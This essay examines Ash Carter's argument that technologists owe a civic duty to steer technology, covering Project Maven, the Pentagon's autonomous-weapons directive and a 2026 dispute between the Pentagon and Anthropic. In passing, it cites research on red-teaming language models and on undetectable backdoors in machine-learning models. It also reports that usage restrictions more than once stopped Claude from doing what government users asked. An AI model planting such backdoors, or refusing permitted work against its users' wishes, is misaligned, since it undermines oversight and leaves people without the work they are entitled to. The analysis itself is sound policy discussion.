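Some Manhattan Project scientists, whom Carter did not mention, objected before the United States used the bomb. In June 1945 a committee led by James Franck at the project's Chicago laboratory urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before any attack on Japan. In July Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade the government to start work on the bomb, wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use the weapon unless Japan had heard the full terms of surrender and refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues also signed it, but it did not reach Truman before the bombing. Joseph Rotblat had already left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up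 on building its own bomb.

Carter could have claimed all of them as examples of the duty, because helping to steer a technology does not require agreeing with the government or even continuing to build it. Franck and Szilard used their knowledge to warn the government, and Rotblat spent decades on arms control through the Pugwash conferences, which brought scientists together from both sides of the Cold War. But the government went ahead despite the dissenters' advice, and Carter said much more about why technologists should speak up than about what should happen when officials ignore them.

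### Hippies or Snowden?

Carter's explanation of why Silicon Valley distrusted government is also doubtful. In the 2018 lecture he said that its culture had grown out of "the hippie and counterculture movements", though he added that he would not pretend to understand it. In The Atlantic he called it a "libertarian ethos". Yet in his 2015 Drell Lecture he had said most of the technology used in Silicon Valley had roots in government research. His examples, according to the Department of Defense, included a National Science Foundation grant behind Google's search algorithm and a Pentagon competition behind its self-driving cars.

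These claims are compatible, since people can benefit from public money and still distrust the state. Carter (2022) made both in an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, writing that much of digital culture believed "its dynamism springs from its independence from government", when in fact government paid for vital basic research. The funding also suggests another reason for the duty, which is that technologists owe the public something in return for its investment. Carter did not use this reason in the 2017 essay or the 2018 texts, and it might have persuaded people who were unmoved by stories about physicists.

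But the counterculture cannot be the whole explanation. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents about its surveillance programs. The agency's first chief risk officer recalls in CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026) that a "painful chasm" opened between the two afterward. Carter himself spoke of a "Snowden hangover". But people angry about surveillance were objecting to something the government did, and reminding technologists of their civic duty does not answer that objection.

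### Who decides what the public good is?

In 2020 the Harvard Gazette asked Carter how to tell whether a technology served the public good. He talked about why the question mattered but did not offer a test. Laura Manley, whom he hired to build his project at Harvard, tells a similar story in Inkstick Media's *In Pursuit of Public Purpose*. When a colleague opened a presentation with a dictionary definition of "public purpose", Carter interrupted, "No! It comes from here!" and pointed to his head. He said he meant doing the right thing by and for the public.

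Manley tells this fondly and thought Carter was almost always right. But other people are just as sure of their own judgment. Noema's *Silicon Valley Goes To War* points out that technology companies spent years marketing their products, including the social media that Carter thought had gone wrong, as a global public good.

The best reply is that Carter left the decision to democratic institutions. Under his plan for social media, users would choose their feeds and a public commission would write the rules. The Office of Technology Assessment would have given options to members of Congress. Edward Teller, one of Carter's mentors, held a stricter version of this view. He declined to sign Leo Szilard's petition and wrote to Szilard that working out how to make the bomb gave scientists no special claim to a say in its use. Teller thought that responsibility belonged to the people as a whole,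 who first needed the facts.

Carter was not consistent about this, because he also warned technologists that if they stayed out, politicians and judges would make the choices. In a democracy, politicians and judges often should make them. His argument supports telling the public what a technology can do and making it safer, but it does not show that technologists should have more say than anyone else about what the technology is for.

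### Carter's project at Harvard

Carter founded the Technology and Public Purpose Project (TAPP) at the Belfer Center in 2018. According to the center's *Technology and Public Purpose*, the project was based on the belief that there was "no silver bullet" and that solutions needed both government regulation and industry self-governance.

Its fellowships resembled his tours of duty at the Pentagon. People from government, companies and civil society spent an academic year on a problem of their choice. The first seven finished in May 2021, and the Belfer Center's *Technology and Public Purpose Fellowship Recap* (2021) describes some of their work. Liz Sisson wrote a guide to help venture capitalists and startups prevent harmful consequences. Mark Lerner argued that government should hire more technical people, and Devin Gladden argued that drivers should know when they share the road with a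 self-driving test vehicle.

TAPP published short factsheets for policymakers on subjects such as artificial intelligence and post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers). Each explained how the technology worked and gave readers questions to consider. The factsheets did a small part of what the Office of Technology Assessment had done, but TAPP lacked that office's formal place in Congress.

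TAPP also gave an award, the Tech Spotlight, to technologists who had taken the public good seriously. The Belfer Center reported that the first winners, in October 2020, came from more than 200 nominees in 18 countries. The winners were Google's AI Model Cards, which describe what a machine-learning model can and cannot do; a guide to judging the science and safety of stem cell trials; and Spotlight, a tool from the nonprofit Thorn that helps police find children whom traffickers are selling for sex. Thorn's chief executive said the tool had helped identify nearly 15,000 child victims in four years.

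Carter praised the winners for protecting privacy, safety and security, transparency, accountability, and inclusion. That list is more useful than pointing to his head, but its values can conflict. Thorn's software searches large amounts of online data, which helps safety but may reduce privacy. Few people would object when the aim is to rescue children, but the list is no guide to harder cases.

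After Carter died in October 2022, Eric Rosenbach, his former Pentagon chief of staff, and the engineer Venkatesh Narayanamurti took over TAPP. The Belfer Center's *Annual Report 2022* listed the project's priorities for the coming year. In May 2023, more than 175 people came to a TAPP summit in Carter's memory. "We promise to carry the torch forward," TAPP's associate director wrote in the Belfer Center's *Summit Envisions a Future of Public Purpose-Driven Innovation* (2023).

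By that summer TAPP was no longer active. The Belfer Center's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) mentions this in one sentence and gives no reason, but several changes probably contributed. The project had lost its founder. Meghan O'Sullivan became the center's director in July and planned to focus on great power competition, technology and geopolitics, and the energy transition. Rosenbach launched a program on defense and emerging technology the same year. One of TAPP's last reports proposed a new federal agency to oversee digital platforms, although Carter had once used the threat of regulation to scare the industry into acting.

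In September 2024 the center started an Emerging Technology, Scientific Advancement, and Global Policy Program under Michael McQuade, whom Carter had put on the Defense Innovation Board. Carter's widow, Stephanie, said it would "pick up the thread" of his last years, according to Mao and Patel in *Harvard Kennedy School Belfer Center Launches New Program On Technology*. The program covers many of the same subjects and also trains students for government. But its fellowships are for doctoral students and recent PhDs. Carter had wanted working technologists to take a year away from their jobs.

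## What did the duty require of people who build AI, and may they refuse military work?

Carter had made rules for AI long before he founded TAPP. In November 2012, as Deputy Secretary of Defense, he issued Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets" without further action by a human operator. According to a notice the Federation of American Scientists published the following week, the directive was meant to keep such weapons from attacking things by mistake because of coding errors, enemy hacking or confusion between person and machine.

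The central rule required designers to let a weapon's commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without anyone controlling it by hand or staying "in the loop". A new weapon also needs two reviews, one before formal development and one before the military fields it. The Deputy Secretary may waive either "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

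### A human decision, or human judgment?

Carter made the rule sound stricter when he described it to the public. In the 2018 lecture, published by the Belfer Center, he said "there must be a human being making the decision" for any system that used lethal force or assisted in using it, and that there would be "no literal autonomy". In The Atlantic that November, he said only that a human must be "involved in the decision".

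Carter (2022) gave a different account in *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, his essay for *Daedalus*. He pointed out that the directive does not use the phrase "man in the loop", and called such a rule "technically ignorant and utterly infeasible". His example was a guided anti-aircraft missile. In its last moments, it steers itself toward the target using software that engineers wrote and tested years before. No one can approve each correction, and the weapon would be useless if someone had to.

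The 2022 account is closer to the directive's text. Someone who heard the lecture could easily have concluded that a person approves every strike, which the directive does not guarantee. Even in *Daedalus*, Carter began by saying the Pentagon would not use "truly autonomous systems" for lethal force, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US policy does not prohibit them. He may have meant weapons that nobody had decided to use, which would fit his missile example but not the directive's definition of autonomy. He was also imprecise about the history. In the lecture he dated the directive to 2013 or 2014, and in The Atlantic he called it "the memorandum I wrote", although Scharre, now at the think tank CNAS, led the group that drafted it (Scharre, 2023).

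His reason for the rule did not change. He had imagined facing reporters the morning after an airstrike killed innocent people and telling them that the machine had made the mistake. He thought they would rightly reject that answer. The directive addresses this concern fairly well because it makes the people who authorize, direct or operate a weapon responsible for using it carefully and lawfully, but it does less to ensure that they understand what the weapon will do.

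### From transparency to audit

Carter changed his mind more clearly about transparency. In 2018 he said that for almost four decades engineers had been telling him some feature was impossible when they just hadn't bothered to include it. He said engineers who wanted anyone to adopt their algorithm "had better make it transparently accountable", even if that meant changing the design.

Four years later he wrote that AI's methods made "literal transparency" completely impractical. A system reaches its conclusions through enormous numbers of tiny calculations that usually nobody can trace. He didn't mention that he had once demanded something close to literal transparency. He still thought buyers could get engineers to do more by making ethical features a condition of purchase.

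A company would now have to show that it had designed and checked the system carefully, rather than explain each decision. This weaker requirement is sensible, since regulators approve vaccines based on trials without tracing what happens in every patient. But a good audit might not explain why a particular strike went wrong, which is what the reporters at Carter's imagined press conference would want to know.

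### The *Daedalus* method

Carter divided an AI system into algorithms, data sets and applications, and proposed checks for each.

Carter wanted engineers who build algorithms to treat ethics as a design goal from the start. He wanted the government to pay for the basic research, because he thought companies would spend too little on it until something terrible happened. He also wanted rules for the people doing the work, modeled on the "two-man rule" for nuclear weapons, which requires two people qualified in the same specialty to be present whenever anyone handles, moves or repairs a bomb. Even as Secretary of Defense, he was not allowed to be alone with one. AI companies would likewise have several equally qualified people check a design. The government would help certify the results, since it already handles the trade secrets of competing companies. A second AI could test the first by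 feeding it huge numbers of inputs and looking for odd results.

The auditors would ask where the data came from, who had labeled it, whether it was out of date, and whether it included enough examples of unusual cases and minorities. They would also compare the training data with the data the system would receive in use. Carter thought users' consent did not excuse companies' abuses of personal data, because few people understand what they are agreeing to.

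How much checking a system needs would depend on its use. An advertising company can tolerate sometimes showing people the wrong advertisement, but the same rate of error would be unacceptable in policing, health care or war.

An invented example shows how the checks fit together. A company builds software that searches drone video for rocket launchers and marks them for military analysts. The data audit finds that nearly all the training video comes from deserts, although the military plans to use the system in snowy farmland. The video also contains very few water trucks, which look much like launchers from above. The company collects more video. Two engineers must then approve every change to the software, and a checking AI alters shadows, angles and weather in thousands of images to see when the software mistakes a truck for a launcher.

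Suppose the finished system finds 95 percent of launchers and wrongly marks only 1 percent of other vehicles. If it scans 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers, it will correctly mark 95 launchers and wrongly mark 999 other vehicles, so more than nine in ten of its marks will be wrong. That may be acceptable if analysts use the marks to decide where to look next, but it would be disastrous if a commander treated them as a list of targets. Because the same software can be used either way, the check on the application matters as much as the other two checks.

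### How the technical claims have held up

Research supports Carter's worry about data. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified faces by gender. The error rate was at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women, a difference that an overall accuracy figure would not have shown.

Carter was right to retreat on transparency, but perhaps he retreated too far. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced some of the steps by which a language model reached its answers. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they could see the model arrive at Texas and then Austin. But the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Explanations can also mislead. Julius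 Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), studied methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a system's decision. Some produced nearly the same picture after the researchers scrambled what the system had learned. A buyer who simply demanded transparency might get a similarly misleading explanation.

Carter's idea of using a second AI to check the first has proved useful. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues used one language model to write test questions for another and uncovered tens of thousands of offensive replies. But this kind of search can't be the "exhaustive search" Carter wrote of, because even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has more than 10^3,000 possible versions. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and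 colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer could hide a flaw that no practical amount of input-output testing would find. For a weapon, this makes Carter's second human checker more important than his second AI, because the human can watch how the developers build the system.

### The Google employees' objection

Project Maven started in April 2017, three months after Carter left office. It used machine learning to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone video, which the military was collecting faster than analysts could watch. Google helped with the software. In spring 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war."

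Google had assured the employees that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. They answered that once the military had it, the software could easily assist in both. They wrote, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." They asked Pichai to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology".

About a dozen employees resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. The principles still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training. Google dropped both bans in February 2025.

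### Carter's four replies

Carter thought the employees' concerns were "misplaced". In the August 2018 lecture, he gave three replies and asked them to reconsider. He added a fourth reply in The Atlantic.

Carter first said that his directive governed the Pentagon and that Maven had to comply with it. But the directive covers weapon systems, and Maven at that time labeled video. Carter summarized the directive as covering systems "assisting" the use of force, which is broader than the actual text. People still dispute whether it covers software that finds targets. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should extend the definition to such software, because people still read it as being about drones and munitions. By 2026 the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project, was an official long-term program for intelligence and targeting,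 so the employees had been right that the work would not stop at labeling video.

The second reply was that nobody was better placed than Google's engineers to steer the Pentagon in the right direction, and that they should help find solutions, as the atomic scientists had, rather than sit "on the sidelines". This is a better argument. Google's departure did not stop Maven, because other companies took over the work, and they may have had fewer employees who worried about it. Outsiders could also influence policy, since the Pentagon adopted the Defense Innovation Board's ethical principles for AI in 2020 and later wrote them into the directive. But the board advised the Secretary of Defense, whereas an engineer labeling trucks has little say over what the military does with the labels. The employees who protested had more influence than most engineers ever do, because they changed Google's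 policy for nearly seven years.

Carter also asked whether the employees were comfortable working in China, where he said no boundary separated companies from the People's Liberation Army. This was a fair question for Google's management, but it was a charge of inconsistency, and an inconsistent company can still be right about Maven. Employees were concerned about China too, and that same month more than a thousand of them protested against Google's plans for a censored Chinese search engine.

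Finally, Carter wrote that "we are, after all, defending our fellow citizens and common values". Defense is a public good, so it protects even people who refuse to help with it. But not every military project makes citizens safer. In 1984, while the Pentagon was promoting a space-based missile shield, Carter told the public that such a shield would not protect them.

Technologists and government were supposed to work out public purpose together. In these replies, the government has already chosen the purpose, and the technologists' job is to help carry it out well. None of the four allows for an engineer who studies a project and concludes that the public would be better off without it. Some of the atomic scientists had reached a similar conclusion about using the bomb.

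The case against refusing is serious. Voters elect the government but not Google's engineers, who rarely know all the military facts. If a few companies control a technology the country needs, their refusal can come close to a veto over defense policy. But an engineer who resigns usually has no such power, and neither does a company with several competitors. Refusal can serve the public by warning that the people who understand a system do not trust it for a certain job. Being able to refuse also makes technologists' advice harder to ignore. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people's complaints carry more weight when they are able to leave. Carter wanted technologists to have a voice, but he gave too little thought to whether it would carry weight if they couldn't refuse the work.

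### The directive in 2026

In January 2023 the Pentagon replaced the 2012 text with *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), which kept the phrase about appropriate human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the new version for leaving the old ambiguities in place. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed memorandum NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and required a review every year after that.

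The deadline passed in early September. The Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The law requires the Secretary to tell Congress's defense committees about any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid rewrite of the directive could endanger American troops and allies, and asked what Hegseth would do to limit the risk if the new version shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment (Gallego, 2026). The Pentagon has told the public very little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed (DefenseScoop, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal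 force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Such a law would be harder to change than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite itself.

The military is meanwhile preparing to use far more autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command. Planners want to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Creating the command requires legislation, though the planners wrote in their memo that the Secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. That does not change the standard of human judgment, but it may make the standard harder to meet, because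 a commander who can think carefully about launching one drone may find it much harder to do so with a thousand.

### A supplier that tried to set limits

The clearest recent test of the insider's power involves Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Unlike the Google employees, it wanted to work with the military. It had loosened its terms for national security customers, but they still could not use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

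In March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon ordered its products removed within 180 days. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon worried, with some reason, that the company's restrictions could make Claude stop working during an operation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the restrictions had more than once kept Claude from doing what government users asked. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, although the company suggested this was a misunderstanding.

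The courts have disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, according to the newsletter article *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a broader law. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, and that the company's good intentions did not matter. In their view "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the law at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that was open about its limits. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when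 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

A company should not be able to redirect a military operation halfway through, and elected governments must be able to choose their weapons. But the government can protect both interests by buying from another supplier. Punishing a supplier for openly stating its limits teaches other suppliers to keep quiet about theirs, and the Pentagon then loses the technical advice that Carter wanted insiders to give.

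Anthropic's experience counts against Carter's second reply. The company was inside, knew the technology well, and gave the kind of advice about reliability that he had asked technologists for, yet it could set limits only as long as the customer accepted them. NSPM-11 restricts companies further. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against its policy, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), and to write contracts that stop suppliers from disabling important systems without federal approval. A company with doubts about how the military might use its model will have to settle them before it signs.
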